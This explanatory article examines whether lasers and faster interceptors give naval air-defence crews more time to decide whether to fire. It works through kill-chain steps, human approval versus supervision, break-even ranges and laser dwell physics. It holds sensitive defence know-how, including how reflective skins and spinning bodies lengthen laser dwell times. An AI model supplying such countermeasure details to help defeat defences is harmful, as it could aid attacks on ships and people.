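# Do lasers and faster interceptors give human decision-makers more time?

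## From detection to interception: the steps and where a person decides

Air and missile defence means finding incoming aircraft, missiles, rockets and drones and stopping them before they do harm. Defenders usually have little time. Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile 24 km away, flying at three times the speed of sound. It will arrive in about 24 seconds. In that time the crew and the ship's computers have to notice it, work out what it is, choose a weapon and fire, and the weapon has to reach the missile.

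Until recently that weapon was nearly always a gun or an interceptor, meaning a missile or guided shell that a defender fires to destroy an incoming missile, rocket or drone. Several armed forces are now adding high-energy lasers, which damage a target by heating one spot on it with a beam of light. An interceptor takes time to fly to its target, while a laser beam arrives effectively at once, crossing a kilometre in about three microseconds (millionths of a second). This raises the question of whether a weapon that reaches its target sooner gives a person more time to decide whether to fire it.

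In principle, lasers and faster interceptors allow more time for a decision. Defenders must destroy an incoming target before it comes within a certain distance of the ship or site under attack, called the keep-out distance. The latest moment to fire is the last point at which a shot can still do this. Decision time runs from when the defenders have a usable track of the target until that moment. Each second cut from the weapon's travel time moves the latest moment to fire one second later, which adds a second of decision time. A person may use that time, but software may use it instead, or the crew may fire early and leave it unused.

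### One engagement, step by step

US military doctrine divides an engagement into six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, Johnson, Green and colleagues split these into 28 smaller functions to see where artificial intelligence might help a warship's crew. The order to fire is number 22. The 21 functions before it include classifying the contact, checking the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when a crew may shoot) and working out how much time remains. A faster weapon shortens none of these 21, which make up most of the list. The number of functions doesn't measure the time they take, though, since some take milliseconds and others many seconds.

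Detection is automated. Radar searches the sky continuously, and software turns repeated echoes into a track, a running estimate of where an object is and where it is heading. With a laser, cameras then do much of the tracking. *NPS Develops AI Solution to Automate Drone Defense with High Energy Lasers*, an account of research at the US Navy's Naval Postgraduate School, describes a typical engagement with a drone. Radar passes the contact to the laser, and the operator starts tracking the drone with a wide-view infrared sensor. The laser's own telescope, which has a much narrower view, then takes over, and fast-steering mirrors maintain the lock.

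Identification takes longer, and a person does much of it. In that same engagement, the operator compares the picture on a screen with reference images to identify the drone's type, and judges which way it is facing. The operator needs both to locate the drone's weak spots. Distance and turbulent air blur the picture and slow the operator down. The more serious question is whether the contact is hostile at all. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner and killed all 290 people on board, which Johnson and colleagues cite as an example of a decision made under stress and time pressure.

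A laser may help here because it comes with a good telescope, a benefit unrelated to its speed. The designers of an early US Navy laser aboard USS Ponce expected the crew to use it for several hours a day. According to the retired general Obering (2020), in *Directed Energy Weapons Are Real . . . And Disruptive*, the crew used it for surveillance nearly around the clock.

The battle management system, meaning the software and crew that combine sensor data, rank threats and assign weapons, then chooses a weapon. A warship usually has a layered defence, with several weapons of different ranges, so that if one misses a threat, the next can engage it. The choice between missiles and guns depends mainly on range, with missiles used far out and guns close in. Taylor (2026), in *When Lasers Join the Fight*, reports on Naval Postgraduate School research which finds that with lasers the choice depends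 on time: how long the beam must stay on, and how long the ship's power and cooling can sustain it.

A laser raises more questions before the shot, and the operator has to consider some of them. The National Interest's *How Artificial Intelligence Enables Lasers to be Weapons of the Future* lists them: whether to destroy the target or disable it, where to aim, how much power will reach the target, how long to hold the beam there, how the weather will affect the beam, and whether the ship has enough electricity. A high-power microwave weapon, which disables electronics with radio energy, adds another option. *Directed Energy Futures 2060* (2022), a forecast by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes the microwave beam as a cone that can be several degrees across, wide enough to hit several drones at once.

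Once the weapon is chosen, either a person or software that people have authorised in advance gives consent to fire. An interceptor then needs flyout time, the time from launch until it meets the target. A laser has negligible flyout time but needs dwell time, the time its beam must stay on one spot of the target to disable it. If the drone moves and the beam wanders across its surface, the heat spreads out and no single spot gets hot enough. AFRL estimates that lasers in the hundreds of kilowatts may need several seconds to break metal or other hardened materials at tactical distances.

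Several targets leave less time to decide. A laser needs time to move to each new target and lock on, known as the retargeting time. A ship can have several interceptors in the air at once, but a single laser has to engage targets one at a time. In a saturation attack, where there are more simultaneous targets than the defence can engage one after another, the laser needs any spare seconds from the first drone to engage the drones behind it.

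The last step is to check whether the shot worked. After a missile shot, the crew has to wait and then assess the damage. With a laser, Defense Media Network reports, the crew can do this through the same optics that point the beam. Taylor still counts assessment among the points where lasers require extra decisions. While the beam is on, a person or a program has to judge whether the drone is out of action and the laser can move to another target.

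These steps form only a loose sequence, and Johnson and colleagues stress that the functions overlap, recur and run at the same time. Radar keeps searching while the crew studies a contact, and software can choose a weapon and turn it towards the target while a person is still looking at the picture. But where a person must consent, they must do so before the shot, and slow identification delays even the fastest weapon. AFRL calls the speed-of-light figure on its own "potentially very misleading" because every weapon needs time for the earlier stages. It estimates that finding, tracking and targeting today take seconds at the fastest, and that human reaction time is one of the limits.

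### Human approval and human supervision

Under human approval, commonly called having a human "in the loop", the system fires only after a person consents to that engagement. A slow operator may therefore let the target through.

Under human supervision, with a person "on the loop", the system fires by itself unless the person stops it. A slow operator may therefore let a mistake through. The American Security Project, a US think tank, gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun for the close defence of warships, when it runs in autonomous mode.

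When a person must approve each shot, being able to fire later gives them more time to assess the target and still approve in time. When a person only supervises, it gives them more time before the shot only if the designers have set the software to wait. A system that fires as soon as it has a good track will fire just as early with a laser as with a missile. A laser does give the supervisor a little time after firing starts, because they can still switch it off while the beam dwells on the target.

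The two labels can also apply to different steps of the same engagement. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School trained image-recognition software on many thousands of pictures of one type of drone, the Reaper, so that it could choose the aim point and keep the beam there. They describe the operator of the tracking system, who used to steer it by hand, as moving from in the loop to on the loop. The purpose is to speed up engagements, especially against swarms. A person could supervise the tracking and still have to approve the shot.

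### Two opposed expectations

Some expect speed-of-light weapons to reduce the pressure to automate air defence. The usual argument for handing it to software is that people are too slow. A weapon that reaches its target at once would give the crew back some time. They could wait to see whether an unknown aircraft turns away or answers the radio, and still shoot in time if it does neither.

Nobody seems to have argued at length that lasers give people more time to decide. People who write in favour of lasers value their speed for other reasons. The Defense Science Board's *High Energy Laser Weapon System Applications* (2001), advice to the US Department of Defense, listed speed-of-light engagement alongside "greatly enhanced multi-target engagement". In *Directed-Energy Weapons*, Ellis (2015) described their promise as new ways to attack and defend, low cost per shot and flexibility. *Light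 speed weapons?*, an April 2026 paper from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, praises near-instant effects and the ease of redirecting the beam to another target, but does not list time for a person to think among the advantages. This suggests that few people are buying lasers to gain such time, though it doesn't refute the idea that lasers could provide it.

Many writers expect the opposite, that fast weapons will encourage fast, automated use. Obering, a former director of the US Missile Defense Agency, writes that very short engagement timelines "will likely necessitate" artificial intelligence for the United States to exploit speed-of-light weapons. (He led directed-energy work at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton when he wrote this, and he calls for more spending on such weapons in the article.) Timperlake (2025), in *The Strategic Imperative of Directed Energy in USAF Airpower*,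 begins his case for lasers with the need to see, decide and act faster than an adversary. Taylor concludes that automation "becomes hard to avoid" once ships carry both lasers and missiles. The broader worry predates all three works and gave Adams (2001) the title *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*.

AFRL goes furthest, hoping to cut targeting and engagement to milliseconds by 2060 and to use the saved time for more intercepts. It also predicts that battle may by then move faster than a person can think.

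These writers agree on automation for different reasons, and the speed of the beam is seldom the main one. Obering is concerned with the speed of threats such as hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The Naval Postgraduate School team worries about the number of drones, and Taylor about the number of variables. Most of these pressures disappear when a laser is used instead of an interceptor against one slow drone on a clear day.

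AFRL comes closest to blaming speed itself. It describes laboratory simulations in which opposing directed-energy systems change frequencies and tactics by themselves within milliseconds. These simulations involve weapons fighting each other, which is quite different from a crew deciding about an unidentified aircraft. But they do point to a complication, which is that a laser may give time to the side that fires it while taking time from the side it hits. Laser Focus World's *Laser weapons pose a "lose-lose" dilemma* explains that no flash or pulse can reach the target ahead of the beam, so the target gets no warning.

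Automation can also leave the order to fire with a person. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, treat it as a source of decision aids that help overwhelmed crews with battle management. The US Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) built such an aid for laser operators and tested a simulated version with sailors, measuring engagement time, the sailors' trust and workload, and how many targets they neutralised. Its engineers reported that person and machine did better together than either did alone. An aid like this could give an operator more time to decide whether to fire, or it could let the operator engage more targets per minute.

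So both expectations rest on the same physics, that a weapon which reaches its target sooner can be fired later. They differ on how people use the extra time, and on whether attackers eliminate it by sending faster weapons or more of them. That leaves two questions. How many seconds does a faster weapon gain after accounting for dwell time, short range, weather and the need to engage the next target? And what do crews, commanders and designers use those seconds for?

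## Calculating the latest moment to fire

Working out how many seconds a weapon leaves for a decision takes nothing harder than subtraction, counting back from the moment the target reaches the keep-out distance:

> Latest moment to fire = time the target reaches the keep-out distance − flyout time (for an interceptor) or dwell time (for a laser)

> Decision time = latest moment to fire − time at which a usable track exists

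Naval analysts often do the same calculation with a diagram. Smith (2010), in *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs*, plots distance from the ship against time. The attacking missile is a line sloping down towards the ship, each interceptor is a line sloping up from it, and they meet where the lines cross. Smith fits in as many shots as the time allows, but finding the latest moment to fire requires only the last useful interceptor line, which meets the missile at the keep-out distance. The latest moment to fire is the time at which that line leaves the ship.

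### A missile at 300 metres per second

Suppose a missile is heading straight for a ship at 300 metres per second (m/s). It is a sea-skimmer, which flies a few metres above the waves to stay below the radar's horizon for as long as possible. Radar first detects it at 28 km and has a usable track 10 seconds later. The crew wants to destroy it at least 2 km away. The results below are illustrative calculations, though most of the inputs are close to published figures.

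This speed is typical of anti-ship missiles. *Kinematic Analysis of the Standard Missile-2 Block IIIA Surface-to-Air Missile* (Huising, 2024), a thesis on defending ships against Houthi weapons in the Red Sea, gives 306 m/s for the C-802. Of the 19 anti-ship missiles in Smith's tables, 15 fly at 0.8 or 0.9 times the speed of sound, and the other four at two to three times.

The detection range follows from the curve of the Earth. Smith and Huising use almost the same formula, which allows for the slight bending of radar waves around that curve:

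> Radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with both heights in metres

Smith calculates that the horizon from a 17 m mast is 24.1 km for a missile flying at 3 m and 26.2 km for one at 5 m. A range of 28 km corresponds to a missile flying at about 7 m.

The keep-out distance is needed because wreckage keeps moving after an intercept. Ousborne, in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, warns that slow interceptors may hit missiles so close to the ship that debris damages it. Willis (2011), in *Sorting Out Collateral Damage*, adds that a successful intercept doesn't remove every hazard, particularly if the missile carries a weapon of mass destruction. The 2 km distance and the 10 seconds for a track are round numbers, although Smith also allows a ship 10 seconds to react between shots.

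On these assumptions, the missile reaches 2 km after 86.7 seconds. An interceptor averaging 600 m/s needs 3.3 seconds to get there, so the crew must launch it by 83.3 seconds. Forming a track takes 10 of those seconds, which leaves a decision time of 73.3 seconds. An interceptor averaging 1,200 m/s needs only 1.7 seconds, which raises the decision time to 75.0 seconds.

A laser with a dwell time of 5 seconds has to start firing by 81.7 seconds, when the missile is still 3.5 km away. That leaves 71.7 seconds for the decision. Doubling the interceptor's speed gains less than 2 seconds, because even the slower interceptor takes little time to fly 2 km. Replacing the slower interceptor with a laser loses about the same amount.

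The laser's result depends on the dwell time of 5 seconds, but dwell time varies with the target, the beam and the weather. *Armoured Fighting Vehicle Team Performance Prediction against Missile Attacks with Directed Energy Weapons* (2021), a mathematical model of vehicles defending one another, assumes an average of 3 seconds. With that figure, the laser would leave 73.7 seconds, a third of a second more than the slower interceptor but still less than the faster one.

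### The break-even range

A laser does better when the crew has to destroy the missile farther away. If the limit is 10 km instead of 2 km, the missile reaches it after 60 seconds, and the latest moments to fire are 43.3 seconds for the slower interceptor, 51.7 seconds for the faster one and 55 seconds for the laser. Getting a track takes 10 seconds, which leaves 33.3, 41.7 and 45 seconds to decide. The laser gives the crew 11.7 seconds more than the slower interceptor and 3.3 seconds more than the faster one, provided it can start burning the missile at 11.5 km.

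Somewhere between 2 km and 10 km, then, the slower interceptor and the laser must come out equal. An interceptor's flyout time is the distance to the intercept divided by its average speed, while the laser's dwell time in this simple model is the same at any distance. The two are equal when:

> Break-even range = interceptor's average speed × dwell time

For an interceptor that flies at 600 m/s and a laser with a dwell time of 5 seconds, the break-even range is 3 km. If the interceptor flies at 1,200 m/s, it is 6 km. The laser gives the crew more time to decide only if they need to destroy the target beyond that range. At shorter ranges, the crew can wait longer before firing if they use the interceptor. The target's speed doesn't affect the break-even range, because the crew counts back from the same arrival time whichever weapon they use. Improving either weapon reduces the other's advantage.

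This limits a claim that supporters of lasers sometimes make in passing. In *Directed Energy and Fleet Defense*, US Navy captain McCarthy (2000) argues that any time a laser saves in reaching the target becomes extra time to find it, identify it and fire. McCarthy gives the example of a sea-skimming missile flying at four times the speed of sound. Even if the ship launches an interceptor the instant the missile crosses the horizon, the two meet no farther out than about 7 nautical miles (13 km). A laser that needs 2 to 5 seconds could destroy the missile at 16 to 18 nautical miles (30 to 33 km).

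These distances imply that the ship first sees the missile at about 36 km and that the interceptor averages about 760 m/s, well below its top speed because it starts from rest. It therefore takes about 17 seconds to cover 13 km. A laser would free 12 to 15 seconds at that distance, so McCarthy is right about intercepts that far away. But the break-even range for the same weapons is only 1.5 to 3.8 km, and a laser would free no time for intercepts closer than that.

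McCarthy's comparison also assumes that both weapons fire as soon as the missile is sighted. The laser then destroys the missile farther away, but the crew gets no extra time to decide. The crew could instead delay firing the laser and destroy the missile at 13 km, where the interceptor would have destroyed it. If forming a track took 10 of the seconds gained, 2 to 5 seconds would remain for the decision.

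Whether a laser can work beyond the break-even range depends on its reach. The beam has to reach past the point of destruction, since the target keeps flying while it heats up:

> Required reach = distance at which the target must fail + target speed × dwell time

Against the 300 m/s missile, the laser needs a reach of 4.5 km to break even with the slower interceptor and 7.5 km to break even with the faster one. *Navy Shipboard Lasers* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, puts the reach of such lasers at about one mile (1.6 km), perhaps eventually rising to a few miles. So today's shipboard lasers work mostly at distances where, by the formula, they offer no time advantage over an interceptor, unless the interceptor is slow or the dwell time is short.

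A short reach also narrows the period in which the crew can usefully fire. Suppose a laser reaches 5 km and has to destroy the 300 m/s missile by 2 km. The missile comes within reach at 76.7 seconds, and the latest moment to fire is 81.7 seconds. The crew has more than a minute to think before the missile comes within reach, but then only 5 seconds in which to fire. With a longer-reach interceptor, the crew could have fired at almost any time after the track formed.

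### A missile at 1,000 metres per second

A missile at 1,000 m/s flies at about three times the speed of sound, like the fastest missiles in Smith's tables. If radar detects it at the same 28 km, it reaches 2 km after only 26 seconds. The laser must start firing by 21 seconds, when the missile is 7 km away, which leaves 11 seconds to decide. The two interceptors leave 12.7 and 14.3 seconds. A laser with a reach of 5 km couldn't stop this missile, because the beam needs 5 seconds and the missile would fly from 5 km to the 2 km limit in 3 seconds.

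The next table gives the decision time in seconds for all four cases. Every figure is illustrative and is based on detection at 28 km and a usable track 10 seconds later.

| Missile speed and where it must fail | Interceptor at 600 m/s | Interceptor at 1,200 m/s | Laser with 5 s dwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, at 2 km | 73.3 | 75.0 | 71.7 |
| 300 m/s, at 10 km | 33.3 | 41.7 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 m/s, at 2 km | 12.7 | 14.3 | 11.0 |
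| 1,000 m/s, at 10 km | none | none | 3.0 |

The last row is the best case for the laser. To meet the fast missile at 10 km, the crew would have to launch the slower interceptor 1.3 seconds after detection and the faster one 9.7 seconds after, in both cases before they had a usable track. Only the laser leaves them any time to decide, but it would have to reach 15 km, far beyond what the Congressional Research Service expects of shipboard lasers.

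### Seeing the missile sooner

For a ship defending itself at close range, the type of weapon has a small effect on decision time. The detection range and the missile's speed matter much more. The next table varies one factor at a time from the first case above, which has a 300 m/s missile, a 2 km limit and a 600 m/s interceptor.

| Change | Effect on the 73.3 seconds |
|---|---|
| Interceptor twice as fast | +1.7 s |
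| Laser with 5 s dwell instead of the interceptor | −1.7 s |
| Usable track after 5 s instead of 10 s | +5 s |
| Radar at 27 m above the sea instead of 17 m | +15 s |
| Missile at 204 m/s instead of 300 m/s | +41 s |
| Missile at 1,000 m/s instead of 300 m/s | −61 s |

Both radar heights are plausible, since Smith assumes 17 m for a US destroyer and Huising estimates 27.25 m for a Dutch air-defence frigate. The 204 m/s speed is Huising's figure for the Quds family of cruise missiles, which the Houthis also have. Each extra kilometre of warning adds 3.3 seconds against a 300 m/s missile, so doubling the interceptor's speed gains no more time than detecting the missile 500 m farther away.

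Detection range also varies a great deal from day to day. CIMSEC, an online forum on naval affairs, published a chart of the range at which one type of US Navy radar gained a track in 20 live-fire exercises. Conditions such as humidity, wind, and sea and air temperatures changed that range by as much as a factor of three to four. If bad conditions cut the 25 km tracking range in the worked example to a third, the decision time with the slower interceptor would fall from 73.3 to about 18 seconds. Even a weapon that worked instantly would restore only the 3.3 seconds of flyout.

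A rotating radar can also reduce the time available, because it may be pointing elsewhere when a missile appears. McCarthy estimates that a very fast missile may travel 3 to 4 miles before the radar has its first chance to detect it. At four times the speed of sound, that takes roughly 4 to 5 seconds, about as long as the dwell time in the example. Fixed radar panels that watch every direction would avoid this delay.

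Slow drones are at the other extreme. Huising gives a speed of 38.5 m/s for the Samad-2, a Houthi attack drone. If radar could detect such a small object at 28 km, the crew would have about 11 minutes to decide, and the choice among the three weapons would change that time by less than 4 seconds.

Early warning can outweigh a large difference in the threat's speed. The U.S. Naval Institute calculates that a missile at ten times the speed of sound takes eight minutes to arrive from 1,000 miles away. That is five times as long as the 300 m/s sea-skimmer takes from 28 km. Defenders who detected the faster missile at launch would have more time than a crew that first saw the sea-skimmer as it came over the horizon.

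Weapon speed matters more when the crew has to stop a fast missile far from the ship. Replacing the slower interceptor with a laser gains 11.7 seconds at 10 km whatever the missile's speed, while the higher radar gains only about 4 seconds against a missile at 1,000 m/s. A crew with the slower interceptor also gains 40 seconds by letting the 300 m/s missile come in to 2 km instead of 10 km, but this increases the danger from debris and leaves less room for a second shot.

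Attackers can make the same calculation. Smith concludes that anti-ship missiles succeed more often if they fly lower, which delays detection, and faster, which leaves defenders less time to respond after detection. Ousborne concludes that improving only detection, reaction time or interceptors would not be enough for defenders.

### What the formula leaves out

Decision time is an upper limit on the time for human judgement, because it must also cover the crew's other steps before the shot. McCarthy concedes that detection, acquisition and identification dominate the sequence once the weapon is a laser. Some models allow no time for a decision. Huising's simulations of what a frigate can defend assume that the ship tracks and engages each threat as soon as it crosses the horizon, so in practice every second of thought reduces the area that the frigate can protect.

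Mechanical delays use up more of the available time. Some launchers have to turn and elevate, and an interceptor needs time to ignite. A laser has to turn its optics toward the target, but it can do this while the crew is still deciding.

Assuming a fixed average speed overstates how fast interceptors are at short range, because an interceptor is still accelerating over its first kilometres. A more exact calculation would give a shorter break-even range, which favours the laser. Real interceptor speeds also vary widely by type.

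Many interceptors also have a minimum range, which can reduce decision time by more than a higher speed increases it. In Huising's simulations, this is 9 km for the Standard Missile-2 against sea-skimmers. If that were the ship's only weapon, the crew would have to intercept the 300 m/s missile at 9 km instead of 2 km. Even if the interceptor averaged 1,200 m/s, the decision time would fall from 75.0 to 45.8 seconds. This is one reason ships also carry shorter-range interceptors, such as the Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile, which Smith lists with a minimum range of 1.5 km.

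The example assumes that the missile flies straight at the ship at a steady speed, which simplifies the arithmetic. But a head-on missile is a harder target for a laser, because the beam keeps heating the same column of air, and the heated air spreads and weakens the beam. The Congressional Research Service notes that most laser tests have used targets crossing in front of the weapon, so 5 seconds may be too short for a missile coming head-on.

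Finally, the formula assumes one target and one successful shot. A crew that waits until the latest moment to fire has no time to try again if the shot fails. Firing sooner is more cautious, but each second of margin leaves the crew one second less to decide.

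## How long a laser must hold its beam on a target

A laser's light reaches its target almost instantly, but the beam must stay on one spot for seconds before that spot absorbs enough heat to fail. It delivers energy gradually, whereas an interceptor carries its destructive energy to the target and releases it all at once. A 30-kilowatt (kW) beam has only about the power of ten to fifteen electric kettles.

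The heat needed to disable a target depends on what lies beneath the spot the beam hits. Army Recognition (2025) reports that Israel's Iron Beam, held in place for some seconds, can make the structure fail, disable the fuse, or ignite the fuel. A missile may also become unstable and destroy itself in flight once heat has weakened part of it. A well-chosen aim point can therefore take seconds off the time the beam must stay on the target.

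### From laser power to skin temperature

The spot heats up at a rate that depends on the beam's intensity, meaning the power that lands on each square metre. *Armoured Fighting Vehicle Team Performance Prediction against Missile Attacks with Directed Energy*, the vehicle-defence model that assumes a 3-second dwell, uses this formula for the peak intensity, I:

> I = 6.28 P ÷ [M⁴ + 2.9 (R₀/r₀)² + (πR₀θ/λ)²] × (R₀/λR)² × e^(−γR)

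- P is the laser's output power.
- R is the distance to the target.
- λ is the wavelength of the light.
- R₀ is the size of the beam where it leaves the laser.
- M² is the beam quality, which is 1 for a perfect beam and higher for a real one. M⁴ is its square.
- r₀ measures how well the light waves stay in step as they cross turbulent air. It shrinks as turbulence or distance increases.
- θ is the jitter, the angle through which the beam shakes.
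- γ is the rate at which the air absorbs and scatters the light.

The terms in square brackets account for everything besides distance that enlarges the spot: imperfect optics, turbulence and shaking. The last factor is the share of the light that reaches the target.

The paper gives the jitter as 1, without a unit, which amounts to one radian (about 57 degrees) in its calculations. A 30 kW beam that shook that much would deliver 0.02 watts per square metre at 1 km, far less than sunlight. The intended value was presumably one microradian (a millionth of a radian). With that correction, the formula gives about 91 million watts per square metre at 1 km, where the spot is roughly 3 cm across, and 1.75 million at 5 km, where it is about 15 cm across.

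The same paper models the target's skin as aluminium 1 cm thick that reflects 30% of the light:

> Temperature rise per second = I × (1 − share reflected) ÷ (heat capacity × density × thickness)

At 5 km, the corrected intensity warms this skin by about 50°C per second, so the skin reaches aluminium's melting point of 660°C after about 13 seconds. A skin 2 mm thick takes about 2.5 seconds. These illustrative figures leave out heat that spreads sideways or escapes into the passing air, and those losses would lengthen the time needed. But metal weakens well before it melts, so a part under strain could fail sooner.

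### Why distance matters so much

A beam spreads as it travels. At twice the distance the spot is twice as wide and covers four times the area, so each square centimetre heats up a quarter as fast. If nothing else changes:

> Dwell time at a new distance = old dwell time × (new distance ÷ old distance)²

A laser that needs 5 seconds at 5 km therefore needs 20 seconds at 10 km, ignoring losses in the air. The next table includes those losses, using the vehicle-defence paper's values for fairly clear air. All figures are illustrative dwell times in seconds.

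| Distance | Spreading only | With absorption and scattering | With turbulence as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 km | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 km | 20 | 37 | 49 |

A target becomes easier to damage as it flies towards the laser. At 300 m/s, it gets 1.5 km closer during a 5-second burn, so the beam does more damage near the end of the burn than at the beginning.

The rule also changes the comparison with interceptors, because the break-even range was based on a dwell of 5 seconds at every distance. A laser that needs 5 seconds at 5 km needs only 0.8 seconds at 2 km, while the 600 m/s interceptor takes 3.3 seconds to fly that far. The laser would be slower than the interceptor only beyond about 8 km. A weaker laser that needs 5 seconds at 1.6 km, roughly the reach of today's shipboard lasers, would be slower beyond about 850 m. Whether a laser saves time at short range therefore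 depends heavily on its power.

### Haze, turbulence, rain and fog

Water vapour, salt, dust and smoke absorb or scatter laser light. Designers can choose wavelengths that water vapour absorbs only weakly, which the Congressional Research Service calls "sweet spots". RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, says absorption is why Iron Beam could destroy rockets only at short range, reportedly less than 10 km.

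Longer wavelengths can reduce the light lost to scattering but increase the light lost to absorption. In *Propagation of High Energy Laser Beams in Various Environments*, written for the US Naval Research Laboratory, Sprangle, Peñano and Hafizi (2007) studied lasers of about a megawatt (1,000 kW), far stronger than those now on ships. They estimated that over 5 km of sea air, scattering by tiny airborne particles removes about half the light at a wavelength of 1.045 micrometres, but only a fifth at 2.141 micrometres. Water vapour absorbs more of the longer wavelength, and the warmed air spreads the beam. In their full simulations over the sea, 50% to 70% of the power reached the target for lasers of up to 1.5 megawatts, and the longer wavelengths did only slightly better.

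Turbulence causes the shimmer above a hot road. Pockets of warmer and cooler air bend a laser beam's light by different amounts, so its spot on the target spreads and wanders. Adaptive optics can correct much of this. A sensor measures how the air distorts light coming back from the direction of the target, and a flexible mirror gives the outgoing beam the opposite distortion, so the air straightens the beam on its way to the target.

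The correction must change as quickly as the turbulence in the air does. *Cassiopee* (2026), a project to develop mirrors and cameras for adaptive optics, calculates that even in good conditions the control loop needs a bandwidth of at least 2,000 cycles per second. Stronger turbulence over longer distances also requires a mirror that can bend further.

Adaptive optics can't make up for light that doesn't reach the target. Lasers "might not work well, or at all, in rain or fog", according to the Congressional Research Service, and Army Technology reports that Iron Beam tends to underperform in heavy dust, fog and cloud. *Distributed laser energy deposition enables fog-resilient optical communications* (2026) describes an experiment in which fog of varying density cut a light beam by 4 to 15 decibels, leaving between 40% and 3% of its power. A laser weapon with the same losses would need between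 13 seconds and more than two and a half minutes to deliver the heat it normally delivers in 5 seconds.

The researchers also fired a second, powerful laser through the fog to clear a path. This recovered most of the lost power, but the clearing laser heated the air, which distorted the first beam. A strong laser weapon might also clear part of its own path. Sprangle and colleagues calculated that an intensity of 2 kW per square centimetre would evaporate enough sea-air droplets to cut scattering to a fifth of its original level within about a second. Dust and soot don't evaporate, and they keep heating the air around them.

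Weather therefore changes how late a crew can fire. A crew that can wait until a drone is 3 km away on a clear day may have to start firing much earlier in haze, or use an interceptor instead. A person or program must estimate the dwell time before the crew can know how long it is safe to wait.

### Thermal blooming

A laser also heats the air it shines through, because the air absorbs a little of the beam. The heated air expands and becomes thinner, so it acts as a lens that spreads the light. Engineers call this thermal blooming.

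As a laser's power rises, a smaller share of it reaches the target, so a stronger laser doesn't always deliver more heat. In simulations by Sprangle and colleagues, the extreme case was sooty city air, where at most about 80 kW reached the target. That took a 200 kW beam, and raising the output further brought no gain.

Wind reduces the problem by carrying the warmed air out of the beam. Swinging the beam sideways to follow a crossing target also helps, because the beam keeps moving into fresh air. But a missile flying straight at the ship stays on the same bearing, so the beam hardly swings, and only the wind or the ship's own movement across the line of fire can clear the path. The Congressional Research Service notes that interceptors or rapid-fire guns may suit these "down-the-throat" shots better. A ship also has the least time for these shots, because a missile flying straight at it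 takes the shortest route.

Sprangle and colleagues simulated a 1.5-megawatt beam aimed for one second at a 100-square-centimetre spot 5 km away over the sea, in a crosswind of 5 m/s. When the beam swung against the wind, more than 70% of its power reached the spot. When it pointed in a fixed direction, as it would against a head-on missile, about 50% did. When it swung with the wind at the speed that kept the air at the target still relative to the beam, less than 5% did, and the beam lost its focus after about 20 milliseconds.

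In a steady crosswind, a laser would need to hold its beam on a head-on missile for about 1.6 times as long as it would when swinging against the wind. Still air is worse, and could lengthen a 5-second dwell to about 50 seconds. Against a head-on missile, the air across the beam is still on a calm day or when the wind blows along the line of fire. A drone drifting with the wind can create the same conditions at its end of the beam. These results come from simulations of very powerful lasers, and blooming should be milder for the 60 kW class of laser that the US Navy has installed.

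A 1977 report for the US Navy, *Laser propagation experiments aerosol and stagnation zone effects*, described zones of still air as potentially "quite serious" for naval lasers. But *Time-dependent propagation of high-energy laser beams through the atmosphere*, from Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, concluded that swinging the beam quickly, combined with a light wind at the laser, would make such zones unimportant in many Army scenarios.

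Ordinary adaptive optics helps little once blooming is strong. *Adaptive Optics for High Energy Laser Systems*, a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that the standard correction performs worse as blooming increases. An alternative method, which uses a model of the air to adjust the laser's power and focus, raised the peak intensity by up to 50% in moderate to heavy blooming. A 50% increase would shorten the dwell by a third, which is useful but far too little to make up for the effect of still air.

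### Jitter, reflective skins and spinning targets

Even in perfect air, a jitter of 10 microradians moves the beam by 5 cm at a distance of 5 km, which lengthens the dwell by about 40% under the formula above. Lockheed Martin says fast and agile targets are harder to keep the beam on. On ships, vibration and the motion of the sea also make the beam harder to hold steady.

Attackers can also build missiles and drones that resist heat. The Congressional Research Service lists shielding, coatings that burn away, highly reflective surfaces, and bodies that spin or tumble, and it expects them to work better against lasers in the kilowatt range than against megawatt ones. Two illustrative calculations show how much they could matter:

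- A skin that reflects 90% of the light instead of 30% absorbs a seventh as much heat, so a 5-second dwell becomes 35 seconds. The gain lasts only as long as the surface stays clean and shiny.
- A missile 30 cm in diameter measures about 94 cm around. If it spins quickly under a 15 cm spot, the heat spreads over about six times the area and the dwell grows roughly sixfold.

These measures add cost or weight, which is a real drawback for an attacker who relies on cheap drones.

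### Published dwell and retargeting times

Greenberg (2026) reports in *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam, pairing missiles with laser pulses* that Iron Beam "is designed to" neutralise targets within four to five seconds of locking on, at ranges of up to 10 km. This is a design claim, and it doesn't specify the distance at which the four to five seconds apply. If they apply at 10 km, then by the distance rule the laser would need little more than one second at 5 km. If they apply at 5 km, it would need 16 to 20 seconds at 10 km, even without losses in the air.

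The Congressional Research Service wrote in December 2024 that a shipboard laser can disable a target "within seconds" and needs several more seconds to turn to the next one. This describes what such lasers could do in general, not the result of a particular test.

The closest thing to a measurement is a report by the German manufacturer Rheinmetall, cited in the vehicle-defence paper, that a 30 kW laser stopped five 82 mm mortar shells from 1 km away in about four seconds. That is less than a second per shell, including the time to move the beam between them, and much faster than in the American description. The short distance explains part of the difference. By the distance rule, a shell that needs half a second at 1 km would need 12.5 seconds at 5 km. The four-second figure is the company's own, and the paper doesn't describe the weather or how the shells were moving.

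Retargeting time depends less on distance and matters only when there are several targets. RSIS reports that generating the beam may also take a few seconds, which makes Iron Beam slower than the Iron Dome interceptor system and less effective against a salvo of rockets.

### High-power microwave weapons

A high-power microwave weapon avoids much of this delay because it doesn't have to melt anything. Its radio waves enter a drone through the wiring, which acts as an unintended antenna, and the resulting voltage disrupts or destroys the electronics. The wide beam can hit several drones at once, but its range is limited and its effect on a given drone is uncertain.

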